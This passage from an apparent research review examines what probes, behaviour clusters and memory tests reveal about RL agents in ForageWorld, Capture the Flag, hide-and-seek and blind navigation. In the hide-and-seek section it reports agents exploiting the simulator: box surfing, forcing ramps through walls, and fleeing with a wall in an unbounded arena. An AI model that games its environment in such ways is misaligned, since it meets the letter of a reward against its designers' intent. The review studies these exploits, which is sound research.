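The agents did not develop this code from the survival reward alone. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the position-prediction objective from training, the probes' accuracy fell to chance for both past and future positions.

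They had also tried several strengths for the objective and chosen one partly for the quality of the position code. This is a reasonable way to make an agent's internal state easy to study, but it means the code is not good evidence of what reinforcement learning produces on its own. Badman and colleagues reported a milder contrast in the earlier agents. Those trained to track their position had "clearer" representations of past and future locations than those that were not.

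Agents trained without the objective performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones. The researchers think this is because the agents could not keep track of their position over long distances. That is plausible, but an extra training signal can also help a network learn in other ways. A better test would disrupt the position code in an agent that had already learned it and check whether the agent got lost.

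Removing the objective barely changed how the agents moved, which makes it harder to connect the position code to planning. If agents with no readable position code still explore in loops and return to patches, those behaviours do not require one. The agents may still encode their position in a nonlinear form that a linear probe misses, or they may navigate by simpler cues, such as their recent heading and what lies nearby.

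### What a forecast of position shows

The objective trained the network to report only its present position, so a readable future position might seem to be something extra that the network worked out for itself. But an agent's position in 50 steps is its position now plus whatever distance it covers in between:

p_{t+Δ} = p_t + d

A probe that decodes p_t but has no information about d can still do well if the agent does not go far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is typically 30 tiles from its start and ends up 12 tiles from its current position after 50 steps. A probe that decodes the current position with an error of 5 tiles, and predicts that the agent will stay there, has a typical error of √(12² + 5²) = 13 tiles. This is far less than the typical 30-tile distance from the start, although the probe contains no information about the agent's intentions.

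Sleep takes up about a quarter of an expert agent's steps and makes such forecasts even easier, because an agent that has just fallen asleep may be on the same tile many steps later. Long straight walks also help, because an agent in the middle of one will probably be farther along the same line soon. Both patterns make past positions easier to decode too, because the agent's current position narrows down where it was 50 steps ago.

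The failure of the egocentric probes fits this explanation. If the egocentric target is roughly d, the agent's displacement from its current position, then the probes could decode the present position from the hidden state but little about future movement. The evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers also describe this target as relative to the agent's body orientation, and a linear probe may be poor at predicting a target that rotates whenever the agent turns.

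There is some evidence in the other direction. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared the weights of probes for past and future positions and found that the probes relied on overlapping sets of units, with less overlap at longer offsets. If the hidden state contained only the present position, the two sets of weights should be similar. But a record of the agent's heading would be enough to make them differ, because a moving agent's future positions lie ahead of it and its past positions behind it.

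A stronger baseline would predict the agent's future position from its current position, its last few moves, whether it is asleep, and what is in view, none of which requires a plan. Researchers could then test whether adding the hidden state improves the prediction. An improvement would not by itself show planning, because the hidden state also holds memories, and an agent that remembers a patch and heads towards it is predictable even if it has not compared any routes.

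The most informative time to test for planning would be when an agent leaves a patch and knows of several others it could visit. If a probe could predict the destination before the agent's first steps revealed it, the agent would have chosen its goal in advance.

### The case for implicit planning

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that their results challenge the view that sophisticated planning and memory need an explicit model of the world. They point to the return trips, the exploration driven by uncertainty and the position code, which researchers usually associate with agents that have such a model. In the abstract, they write of "planning-like behavior", which fairly describes how the agents act.

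In an April 2026 account of the work, Simmons-Edler and colleagues go further, calling the ability to read future positions "a strong indicator of planning". They find it striking because nothing in the training required a plan or a model of the world. They also give the range of the forecasts as "at least" 50 to 100 steps, where the original paper said "up to", and add that agents plan their returns to patches hundreds of steps ahead. The direct trips support memory over hundreds of steps, but the patch-choice model extends only 50 steps ahead and the probes at most about 100.

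In the same account, the researchers concede that behaviour alone can hardly show whether the agents plan. An agent walking towards food could be planning its route, deciding at each moment from memory, or following a simple rule. The researchers therefore rely mainly on the probes, but smooth movement and the added objective cause the most problems for that evidence. They also suggest that planning may be a matter of degree, and that a network could do some of it alongside other computations. That may be right, but showing even partial planning would still require evidence that the network evaluates what might happen.

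Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) instead built planning into their foraging agents in *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*. Each agent sees only the neighbouring cells of a grid, stores what it finds, builds a map from those memories and searches the map for a path to food. If an unexpected barrier blocks the way, it updates the map and searches again. In harder environments, these agents needed as little as a twentieth of the steps taken by simpler agents, which mixed random moves with moves that brought them closer to the food. This advantage depended on the world not changing too fast and the planning agents not losing track of their position too badly. Comparing ForageWorld agents with both kinds of hand-built forager would show which kind they resemble, especially when something blocks a familiar route.

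The ForageWorld evidence falls short of each of the three conditions that Bush and colleagues set for planning. To form a plan, an agent has to represent a sequence of future actions, but the probes recover a likely future position, which may reflect only the agent's current position and direction of movement.

There is also no evidence that the agents evaluate plans by predicting their consequences. The patch-choice model comes closest, since agents seem to favour patches with more cows and fewer predators. But training could have taught the network to head for such patches without predicting what would happen there. An experimenter could test for evaluation by looking for signs of two possible destinations in the hidden state, then making one destination worse and seeing whether the agent switches before it sets out.

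The remaining condition is that plans influence what the agent does. To test this, researchers would have to change the destination represented in the hidden state and watch where the agent goes, as Bush and colleagues did with the plans of their Sokoban agent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues only read from the hidden state, so they can't rule out that even a genuine forecast of the agent's route has no effect on its choices.

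## Capture the Flag: knowledge, tactics and memory over 450,000 games

Simmons-Edler and colleagues followed behaviour throughout training but probed the hidden state at only a few checkpoints. DeepMind had kept a fuller record several years earlier, using agents that play Capture the Flag in the first-person video game Quake III Arena. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018, published in *Science* in 2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues tracked what probes could read from the agents' hidden state, which tactics the agents used and which stored memories they retrieved.

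### The game and its players

Two teams try to take each other's flag. A player scores by touching the flag in the opposing base and carrying it home while their own team's flag is there. Players can also tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their own base. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins.

The agents trained in teams of two. Each saw only a first-person image of 84 by 84 pixels, 15 times a second, and chose among 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. For each game the software either built a new indoor maze or picked one of 1,000 outdoor landscapes, so memorising a layout helped little.

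Winning is a poor training signal because the result comes only after 4,500 steps. An agent that the researchers trained on wins and losses alone learned nothing. They therefore gave each agent an internal reward:

r_t = w(ρ_t)

Here ρ_t is the game event at step t, and w is a table with a value for each of 13 events, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. The values started at random. Thirty agents trained as a population, mostly with and against players of similar skill. From time to time the system compared two agents and replaced the weaker one's network and reward table with copies of the stronger one's. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%. Reinforcement learning maximised the internal reward, while selection among the agents favoured reward tables that led to wins.

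This makes an ordinary reward curve almost meaningless, because an agent that plays exactly as before earns less if the value of a pick-up halves. Jaderberg and colleagues instead tracked Elo, the chess rating system, in which a side with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven.

The copying also complicates following one agent through training, because an agent's network at 300,000 games may descend from a different agent's network at 200,000. The thirty agents are not independent runs either, because they learned from playing one another.

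### Memory by design

The core of each agent consists of two recurrent networks. The fast one updates its hidden state at every step and the slow one only every 5 to 20 steps, or roughly every 0.3 to 1.3 seconds. The slow network predicts the value of an internal variable over the next few steps, and the fast network revises the prediction as new observations arrive. In simplified form, training maximises

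E[return] − D_KL(Q ‖ P)

where P is the slow network's prediction, Q is the fast network's revision, and D_KL measures how much they differ. The penalty discourages revisions that bring no extra return, which favours consistent sequences of actions. The researchers chose this structure to "promote forward planning and the use of memory".

Both networks also share an external memory, a set of slots that the agent can write to and read from during a game. The agents had these components from the start, so the results can show how training changed their use of them, but not that memory arises from reinforcement learning alone.

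### The run in outline

In *Capture the Flag*, an account for DeepMind's website, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) report that the agents' rating rose steadily throughout training, passing that of average human players after about 100,000 games and that of strong players after about 180,000. The agents' tactics and internal activity changed a good deal during this steady rise.

| Games played | Change |
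|---|---|
| Early | Agents learn to wait in the opposing base for the flag to reappear |
| 45,000 | Many neurons together encode whether the teammate holds the flag |
| About 200,000 | A single neuron encodes it; the agents' play is at its most human-like |
| Around midway | Agents often follow their teammate, then largely stop |
| Towards 450,000 | Agents defend their home base more; memory reads concentrate around the two bases |

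The researchers divide the training run into three phases. They describe no statistical test for placing the boundaries, so the phases are best treated as a way to describe the run rather than as stages detected in the data.

The rating also doesn't separate tactics from aim. Trained agents hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans, and reacted to a newly visible opponent in less than half the time humans took. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to human levels, the agents won less often, but still more often than humans.

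### What the agents knew, and when

To measure knowledge, the researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 features. For each feature, they used logistic regression to train a linear probe on the hidden states of both recurrent networks. The data covered 4.5 million game situations, and the researchers tested each probe on episodes it had not been trained on.

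They scored each probe by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random moment when the answer is yes above a random moment when it is no. Guessing gets 50%. On whether both flags were lying away from their bases, a probe of the fully trained agent's hidden state scored 91%, compared with 70% for an agent that had trained only against itself.

Probes repeated throughout training first detected knowledge of the agent's own base, then of the opposing base and picking up the flag, and later of tagging and the teammate's situation. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that immediately useful knowledge of the flag came first. Exposure may also matter, because players start in their own base and return there whenever an opponent tags them. Even a poor agent therefore sees its own base often, but it may rarely reach the opposing base.

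Some knowledge that the network acquired relatively late could still appear early in the run. Knowing whether a teammate has the flag belongs to this later group, yet the researchers say the network had encoded it by 45,000 games, a tenth of the way through.

The researchers attribute this knowledge purely to reinforcement learning, since nobody trained the agents to answer the questions. But the agents were also trained on two extra tasks, predicting upcoming rewards and learning how to change parts of the image. Predicting rewards from events such as pick-ups and captures could well push a network to keep track of the flags. In ForageWorld, all of the readable position code came from an added objective. The Capture the Flag experiments include no comparison with agents trained without the extra tasks.

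The game displays the status of the flags on the screen, so a probe that reads it from the hidden state may be picking up something the agent can see at that moment. The researchers also ran the probes on an untrained network, which is a useful control because such a network still passes on some information from the image. However, this control doesn't measure how much a probe could learn from the display itself.

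The probes' short time range limits what they can show about memory and planning. At 15 observations a second, 20 frames is about 1.3 seconds. Knowing whether a teammate was in view a second ago requires some memory, but not much. Predicting a second ahead may not require a plan, since an agent in the doorway of the opposing base will probably be inside it by then anyway.

### From many neurons to one

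Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for single neurons that carried a feature. For each feature, a simple algorithm chose one neuron and a threshold, then predicted whether the feature was true from which side of the threshold the neuron's activity fell on. If this rule was right on more than 97% of steps over 100 games, they called the neuron "distinctly selective". The fully trained agent had four such neurons, and the agent that had trained against itself on fixed game points had two.

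One of the four neurons was active when the teammate held the flag. At 45,000 games, this information was spread over many neurons, and at around 200,000 games that single neuron began to encode it on its own. A probe that combines all the neurons could score equally well at both points, so the later point dates a change in how the network stored information it already encoded.

The 97% threshold is easier to meet for rare states. If the teammate held the flag on only 2% of steps, always predicting "no" would be right 98% of the time. A neuron that meets the threshold is therefore more impressive when the state is common.

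It is unclear why the network concentrated the feature in one neuron. A clean signal could help the rest of the network respond when a teammate is carrying the flag. The researchers could have tested this by switching the neuron off at 200,000 games and checking whether the agent stopped supporting the carrier, but they only recorded the neuron's activity.

### A tactic learned and then discarded

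To find tactics without defining them in advance, the researchers cut games into two-second clips. They described each step of a clip with 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent was in its home base or could see its teammate. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a statistical model sorted the clips into 32 clusters. The method was inspired by models of mouse behaviour that divide movement into short, recurring units.

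All the agents in this analysis played in pairs against the same type of scripted opponent, so changes in the clusters between checkpoints cannot come from facing different opponents during the test. But the analysis may miss tactics that agents use only against each other.

Each clip lasts only two seconds, and the cluster names are the researchers' interpretations. A clip of "teammate following" shows an agent close behind its teammate, which could also happen when both are going to the same place. The cluster's frequency is more informative, since following became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. The researchers describe home-base defence as resurging towards the end, so the agents were returning to an earlier tactic.

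They also compared the agents' mix of clusters with that of human players, using the Hellinger distance:

H = √(½ Σ (√p_i − √q_i)²)

where p_i and q_i are the shares of cluster i for the agent and for the humans. The distance is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no cluster in common. The agents came closest to humans at 200,000 games, soon after their rating had passed that of strong players. Presumably much of what they learned after that took them away from the way people play.

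Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) explain that the agents followed their teammates less as they learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. If so, dropping the tactic was a sign of better teamwork, because two players who stay together leave the rest of the map empty and their own flag unguarded.

The agents' internal rewards also changed during training. Early on, picking up the opposing flag earned a large internal reward. That reward later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. A doubling takes about four increases of 20%, unless selection simply favoured agents that had started with higher values. The researchers link the return of home-base defence to the larger penalty.

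The reward could also explain why the agents stopped following their teammates. When an opponent tags a flag carrier, the flag drops, and a teammate close behind can pick it up and collect a reward. As pick-ups became less valuable, so did following. If this explanation is right, the agents stopped because their incentives changed, possibly without any change in their understanding of teamwork.

The researchers could have separated these explanations by tracking the clusters in a population whose reward table never changed. They trained such a population, but they compared behaviour across training only in the agents with evolving rewards. Opponents were also improving, and competition itself can make an old tactic obsolete, as the hide-and-seek agents in the next section illustrate.

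Agents can also abandon a tactic without finding a better one. Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, trained pairs of agents in a simple coordination game in which three combinations of positions earned the same reward. In one run, the pair settled on one combination. In another, one agent stayed with its choice while its partner kept switching, so the pair alternated between two equally good solutions. Someone who saw only the last switch might have mistaken it for progress.

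### Which memories the agents read

Each slot in the agent's external memory has a known origin, unlike the contents of an ordinary hidden state. Jaderberg and colleagues could therefore record where the agent was when it wrote a memory and how often it later read that memory.

An agent that spends half the game in one corridor will store many memories there and might read them often by chance. The researchers corrected for this by comparing the agent's reads with random reads from the places it had visited. To combine results from 1,000 indoor maps, they described each place by its distance from each base.

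The pattern changed considerably over training. By 450,000 games, the agents read memories from near their own base and from just outside the opposing one much more often than expected by chance. In an example game, an agent exploring a new map first recalled the path it had just taken. Later, in almost the same situation, it recalled entering the opposing base.

The researchers suggest that this helps the agents navigate unfamiliar maps. The base entrances are sensible things to remember, because every capture requires a trip between them. But a read log shows only that information reached the network, not that it affected the next move. An agent retrieves memories of this type partly by their similarity to its current situation, so when it is near a base it may retrieve other memories of bases that it doesn't need.

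A comparison on a simpler task gives some support. In a version of the game without opponents, a team of full agents captured 37 flags per match, and a team without the two-timescale design captured 23. The weaker agents had a single ordinary recurrent network in place of the entire core, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the external memory. They still had a hidden state, and they captured more flags than scripted bots, which captured 14.

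A more direct test would be to erase the memories the agent formed at the base entrances halfway through a game. If the agent then took longer routes, but did not when the same number of other memories were erased, we could reasonably conclude that it navigated by those memories. Repeating the test on a series of checkpoints would also show when the ability emerged during training, which the read log can only suggest.

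### Later records of the same kind

Several later projects repeated parts of this record. The closest is a study of OpenAI Five, a model-free system that learned the team game Dota 2 by playing against itself. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained decoders on its hidden state at many points of training. The decoders predicted events such as the destruction of a tower, using a label that grows as the event approaches:

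y_t = max(γ y_{t+1}, x_t)

Here x_t is 1 if the event comes on the next frame and 0 otherwise. With their γ of 1 − 1/900, the label one minute before the event is about 0.6.

The decoders' predictions of the team's own objectives were best after about 10,000 versions of the network, while their predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the end, at 56,000 versions. Raiman and colleagues interpret the predictions as evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead, much further than the probes in Capture the Flag covered.

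The agent doesn't choose what the enemy attacks, so a decoder that predicts those attacks must be relying on a forecast of the game. Its predictions of the team's own attacks may also rely on a forecast rather than a plan. In addition, the decoders were multi-layer networks that could have computed part of the answer themselves, and the researchers report no comparison with decoders trained on the raw observations.

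Other studies also tracked how tactics changed during training. Before *Science* published the Capture the Flag work, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) described in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* how simulated football players progressed from random movement to chasing the ball and then to signs of cooperation. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that, early in training, OpenAI Five favoured large group fights over building up resources and fell far behind when opponents avoided those fights. According to Omidshafiei and colleagues, *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) tracked how often and how far the players passed, and tested whether their internal states predicted future events. A later chess study ran probes at many checkpoints.

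Omidshafiei and colleagues did the most to make the behavioural part of the analysis repeatable. Their method needs only recordings of what the agents saw and did, and by applying it to 50 separate training runs of the coordination game, they could see that only some pairs settled. None of these projects seems to have combined knowledge, tactics and memory reads in one record, so it remains unknown whether a second population in Capture the Flag would also learn to follow its teammates and later stop following them.

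## Hide-and-seek: six stages of strategy and tests of what was learned

In Capture the Flag, it was hard to tell which changes in the agents' play were responses to their opponents. Such responses are easier to see in the simpler game studied in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019), where teams of agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Over hundreds of millions of games, the agents went through six stages of strategy as each team learned to counter the other. The researchers then tested whether the agents could use what they had learned outside the game.

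### The game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers for 240 steps. During the first 40% of the game, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns a reward. After that, each hider receives +1 on every step when all the hiders are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. Seekers receive the opposite. If the hiders stay hidden for a share h of the 144 remaining steps, each of them earns

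144 × (2h − 1)

A hider therefore earns 144 for a perfect game and 0 for staying hidden half the time. Agents also lose reward if they go too far outside the play area. OpenAI notes that nothing in the reward directly encourages them to explore or touch the objects.

An agent can move, grab an object in front of it and drag it along, or lock the object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents receive the positions and velocities of things they can see, rather than pixels. Hiders and seekers share the weights of one recurrent network, but each agent has its own observations and hidden state. The agents learn through self-play with PPO, the algorithm used in ForageWorld.

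### How each strategy creates the next problem

A seeker has little reason to climb a ramp while the hiders are running around in the open. Once the hiders have shut themselves behind boxes, the seeker can use a ramp to climb over. The hiders then have a reason to keep the ramps away from the seekers, which would have wasted preparation time earlier. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum, meaning a series of challenges that the agents create for each other by competing.

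| Strategy | Approximate onset, in episodes | What the agents do | Expected trace in the object counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Start of training | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | Little locking of objects |
| Fort building | 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | More boxes moved and locked during preparation |
| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the fort and climb in | More ramp movement after preparation |
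| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | More ramps moved and locked during preparation |
| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride it to the fort | More box movement after preparation |
| Surf defence | Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | More boxes locked during preparation |

The order of the stages partly reflects the logic of the game. However quickly the agents learned, the hiders could hardly have started defending against ramps before the seekers started using them, because the defence earned no extra reward until then.

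The researchers expected ramp defence to be the last stage, but box surfing appeared about 270 million episodes later. Agents can apply a force to themselves even when they are not on the ground, so an agent standing on a box can grab it and push itself along, taking the box with it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as an exploit of the simulator because the designers wanted strategies that a human player might try.

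In an early version of the game, the arena had no boundary. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. The researchers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it, and the later strategies emerged. An autocurriculum seems to need strategies that the other team can counter, because a team that loses whatever it does gets no useful signal about what to try next.

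### Object counts and reward

Baker and colleagues tracked these changes for three seeds by recording how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of each the agents had locked, both during preparation and over the whole game. When the hiders learned to build forts, for example, they began to move and lock boxes much more during preparation.

The counts are easy to collect at every checkpoint, but they need interpretation. OpenAI points out that the distance an object moves doesn't show which way it went. A seeker surfing a box across the arena could produce the same number as one pushing it around aimlessly. Nobody had predicted surfing, so someone had to watch the games to learn what the movement meant.

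The same ability can also produce different behaviours. Some hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to force it through the wall and out of the game. This denies the seekers a ramp as effectively as locking it does, but it doesn't increase the number of locked ramps, so an experimenter who used only that number to determine when ramp defence emerged would miss it.

Reward is even harder to interpret, because one team's gain is the other team's loss. If both teams improve at the same rate, neither team's reward changes. A team's reward can also fall just after it has learned something useful. Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward keeps falling even after they discover surf defence.

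One possible explanation is that the attack spreads faster than the defence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seekers surf in 10% of games at first and always succeed. Later they surf in 50% of games, but the hiders stop a fifth of these attempts. Surfing now succeeds in 40% of games, so the hiders earn less than before even though they have learned to defend against it. A team's reward can therefore fall as its abilities grow, whereas in the T-shaped corridor the reward curve stayed flat while the agent acquired a memory.

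Ratings such as Elo avoid part of this problem by comparing the current agents with earlier ones. But as OpenAI explains, you can't tell from a rising rating whether the agents have adapted in a new way or improved at something they could already do. The same was true of the steady rise in ratings in Capture the Flag.

### What the sequence depends on

The later stages needed very large-scale training. The default agent learned from batches of 64,000 chunks of ten consecutive steps of play. It reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes, which took 34 hours. Halving the batch to 32,000 made little difference to the number of episodes needed, but training took longer. Agents trained with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never reached ramp defence in the episodes allotted.

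Small batches may give too noisy a signal when the useful behaviour is rare. If nearly every attempt to use a ramp fails, a small batch may contain hardly any successes to reinforce. With an eighth as much independent data, the noise in the average is about 2.8 times as large. Whatever the reason, a missing stage does not prove that a network is incapable of the strategy or that the game does not reward it.

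The stages that emerged also depended on how much the game varied. The standard game randomises the rooms, team sizes, objects and starting positions. When Baker and colleagues reduced this variation, fewer stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes settled on simpler tactics, such as running away with a box as a moving shield. In a predictable arena, a simple tactic may work often enough that agents have little incentive to find a better one.

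Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), a team that included Yi Wu, one of the original researchers, reproduced the first four stages in the same order. In *SRL*, they used the same network, environment settings and PPO settings, but their own training software. Their agents reached ramp defence up to five times faster in real time, and also needed fewer steps of experience. The researchers attribute part of the saving to their software training on more recent data. When they doubled the size of the play area, reaching ramp defence took almost twice as long with the same computing resources.

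The order of the stages therefore seems more reliable than their timing. Even the timings in the original work don't quite agree. The intervals between stages put ramp defence at about 110 million episodes, but the figure given for the default agent is a fifth higher. The difference could come from averaging different runs, or from counting the first signs of a strategy in one case and its regular use in the other.

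*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) reports four stages in a smaller version of the game with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Ramp use again followed fort building, although the training method was different. Every agent in this version can see the full state of the game, so none needs to remember where the ramp is. Progress through these strategies is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned to use memory, even when its network is recurrent.

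Fort building looks more like planning, because what the hiders build during a period without reward helps them later. But the experiment does not test whether the network represents a fort before the hiders build it, or predicts what would happen if they left a gap.

### Five tests outside the game

Baker and colleagues designed five tests to find out whether the agents had learned anything they could use in other tasks. They compared the hide-and-seek network with one that had random weights and one that had trained in a similar world on intrinsic motivation, a reward the agent generates for itself, in this case for reaching situations it had rarely encountered. Comparing it with the second network shows whether any benefit comes from competition or just from long experience with boxes and ramps.

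| Test | What the agent has to do | Hide-and-seek network compared with the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right behind a wall, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than intrinsic motivation |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order that it has to discover | Slightly better than both |
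| Construction from a blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final reward as both, but slightly slower to learn |

In the object-counting test, the researchers froze the network and trained a classifier to read the count from its hidden state. They kept testing for many steps after the last box had vanished, so the classifier could do well only if the hidden state retained what the agent saw. Hide-and-seek doesn't necessarily teach agents to keep a count, even though opponents and objects often go out of view, because a player can do well by remembering roughly where things are without counting them.

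In the other four tests, the researchers trained the network further with a new reward and compared how fast and how far each version improved. Lock and return requires the agent to remember where it started while it searches for the box. Sequential lock is more demanding because the agent has to keep track of which boxes it has visited and whether they are locked. It also has to use ramps to move between the rooms, which have no doors.

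The gains were modest. The shelter construction result is the most surprising, because the task resembles what the hiders had been doing for hundreds of millions of games. OpenAI concludes that the agent has a "latent skill" for placing objects precisely, but that a small amount of further training is not enough for it to use that skill in other contexts.

Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills are entangled. It may not have a general routine for putting a box in a chosen place that works outside the circumstances in which hiders build forts. They suggest that earlier training helped in some tests because the network reused its way of representing objects and their positions. To beat the baselines in the other tests, it would have had to reuse the skills themselves, which they consider much harder.

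That explanation fits the mixed results, but the tests don't establish it. The researchers did not look inside the network for a box-placing routine or try to activate one.

### Is a stage the same as an ability?

When hiders block a doorway, it is some evidence that they can build shelters. Rooms and boxes vary from one episode to the next, so the hiders cannot be replaying a fixed series of movements. They have learned to build shelters across many layouts.

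The transfer tests cast doubt on the further claim that the agents can build shelters whenever one would be useful. In the game, hiders build around themselves under constant threat from seekers, whereas in the test they have to enclose a cylinder, with no opponents. A person would see the similarity at once, but nothing in hide-and-seek rewarded the network for separating the act of building from the reason to build.

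However, the poor transfer doesn't prove that the agent lacks the ability. The agent receives no instructions, so it has to discover from the reward alone that the new task requires a shelter. It might be able to build one and still spend a long time doing other things first. Further training also changes the weights, which could damage the old skill before the agent finds a use for it.

Changing one feature of the original game at a time would help distinguish these possibilities. The hiders could first protect a teammate who cannot move, then a cylinder, and finally a cylinder with no seekers present. If the hiders stopped building only when the seekers were removed, the seekers' presence was probably triggering the behavior. If they stopped as soon as they had to protect something other than themselves, the skill would be narrower than it looks.

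For now, we can say only that a behaviour appeared in one game at 25 million episodes, not that the agents had acquired a general ability to construct things by then.

### AgentGarten: the same game with pretrained agents

In *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026), agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played a version of hide-and-seek. These agents already knew what shelters and ramps are for when the experiment began. One hider prepared the scene, then handed control to one seeker. The agents saw first-person images, had no access to object coordinates, and acted by writing short Python programs.

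The hider and the seeker each learned by keeping notes in a "playbook", a collection of short files that began empty. After every round of five games, each agent reviewed its own programs and what it had seen, worked out what had gone wrong and added lessons for the next round. Hiders were building shelters with movable panels by round 4, and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10. When one seeker jumped from the ramp and fell short, it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

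Those rounds correspond to at most 20 and 50 games, compared with about 25 and 100 million episodes in the original experiment. Chi and colleagues describe this difference in their abstract as a gain in learning efficiency, but caution later in the paper that it isn't a direct ratio. The 2019 agents started from random weights and had to discover how objects behave. GPT-6 Astra had learned about tools and geometry from an enormous amount of earlier training, which the game counts leave out, and mainly had to turn that knowledge into accurate movements.

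Shelters came before ramps in both experiments, but this is weak evidence for a general order of learning. Two strategies can appear in only two orders, and the researchers recorded a single run, so the match could be chance. The game also makes this order more likely, since a seeker has less need to climb a wall before the hider has blocked the entrance. The original experiment is well known, so the model's pretraining data may have included descriptions of these strategies.

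The most interesting stages of the original sequence are ramp defence and box surfing, which Chi and colleagues do not report. A pretrained hider might lock the ramps before any seeker had climbed one, because it could foresee the danger. The 2019 hiders got no reward for locking the ramps until the seekers had learned to use them.

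## Measuring memory: blind navigation agents and probes at forty checkpoints

Hide-and-seek agents could progress through several strategies without remembering much. A blind agent crossing an unfamiliar house must remember more, because it finds the walls only by walking into them. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents on this task and examined what they remembered at the end of training. In *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) probed a different kind of agent at 40 points during training.

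### Crossing a house without sight

The blind agents move through 3D scans of real buildings. In each episode, an agent has up to 2,000 steps to reach a target as much as 30 metres away. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the target.

At each step the agent receives the target's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, and its last action. It has no camera and no sense of touch. Since the simulator supplies its position, it doesn't have to track where it is, but any record of the walls has to come from its memory.

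The network is an LSTM, a recurrent network similar to the GRU in ForageWorld, with a hidden state of 3,072 numbers. It trained for about 2 billion steps in 483 buildings. The agent receives a reward for getting closer to the target along the shortest walkable route and for stopping at the target, minus a small penalty per step. The network has no built-in map, and the researchers added no extra prediction task, so it learned what to remember from this reward alone.

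In 18 new buildings, the agents reached the target in 95.1% of 1,008 episodes. Wijmans and colleagues also measured efficiency by averaging

SPL = S × d / max(d, l)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, d is the length of the shortest path, and l is the length of the agent's path. A successful agent that walks twice as far as necessary scores 50%. The blind agents averaged 62.9%. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of buildings, scored 83.0%. A simple algorithm that heads for the target and follows any wall it hits scored only 46%, even when the researchers told it the better way to turn at each wall.

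The blind agents also followed walls much of the time. When the researchers trained an agent in a single building with fixed coordinates, it learned nearly perfect routes instead of following walls, but it failed completely in new buildings. That agent had stored the building's layout in its weights, so it did not need to discover the layout during an episode.

### How far back the memory reaches

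Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed recurrence from their foraging agents, which can show that an agent needs memory, but not how much. Wijmans and colleagues instead limited a trained agent to its last k observations. At every step they set the hidden state to zero, fed those k observations through the network, and let the agent act on the result.

With k = 1, the agents almost never reached the target. Performance kept improving until k was about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. Many episodes presumably end sooner, so the last gains must come from the longer ones.

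The figure of 1,000 is approximate because the agents never trained with such a limit. The shortened history looks like an episode that began partway along the route, but an agent that really started there might not have made the same moves. Some of the drop could therefore come from an unfamiliar hidden state rather than from missing information.

To check this, the researchers trained new agents with a memory limit from the start. These did better than the original agents did under the same limit, so unfamiliarity with the limit seems to explain part of the drop. Even with k = 256, the largest value the researchers could feasibly train with, the new agents did not match agents with unlimited memory. The evidence that useful memory extends beyond 256 steps is therefore stronger than the evidence for 1,000, but it isn't conclusive, because the limit also made training harder.

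### Giving the memory to a second agent

The next experiment resembles one from 1973, in which Emil Menzel carried a chimpanzee around a field and showed it where he had hidden food. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts instead of retracing his route. Wijmans and colleagues let one agent walk to a target, then placed a second agent at the same starting point with the first one's final hidden state. They trained the second agent separately to use such memories.

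The second agent's SPL was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. This comparison overstates the value of the memory, because only the second agent's average leaves out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent failed. Without those episodes, the first agent's average would be about 66%.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers started some second agents with an empty memory and others with the hidden state of an untrained network that they had moved along the first agent's path. Agents given the trained memory scored 13 points higher on SPL and 4 points higher on success than either control group. The untrained memory was no better than an empty one, so the benefit came from what the first agent had learned to store.

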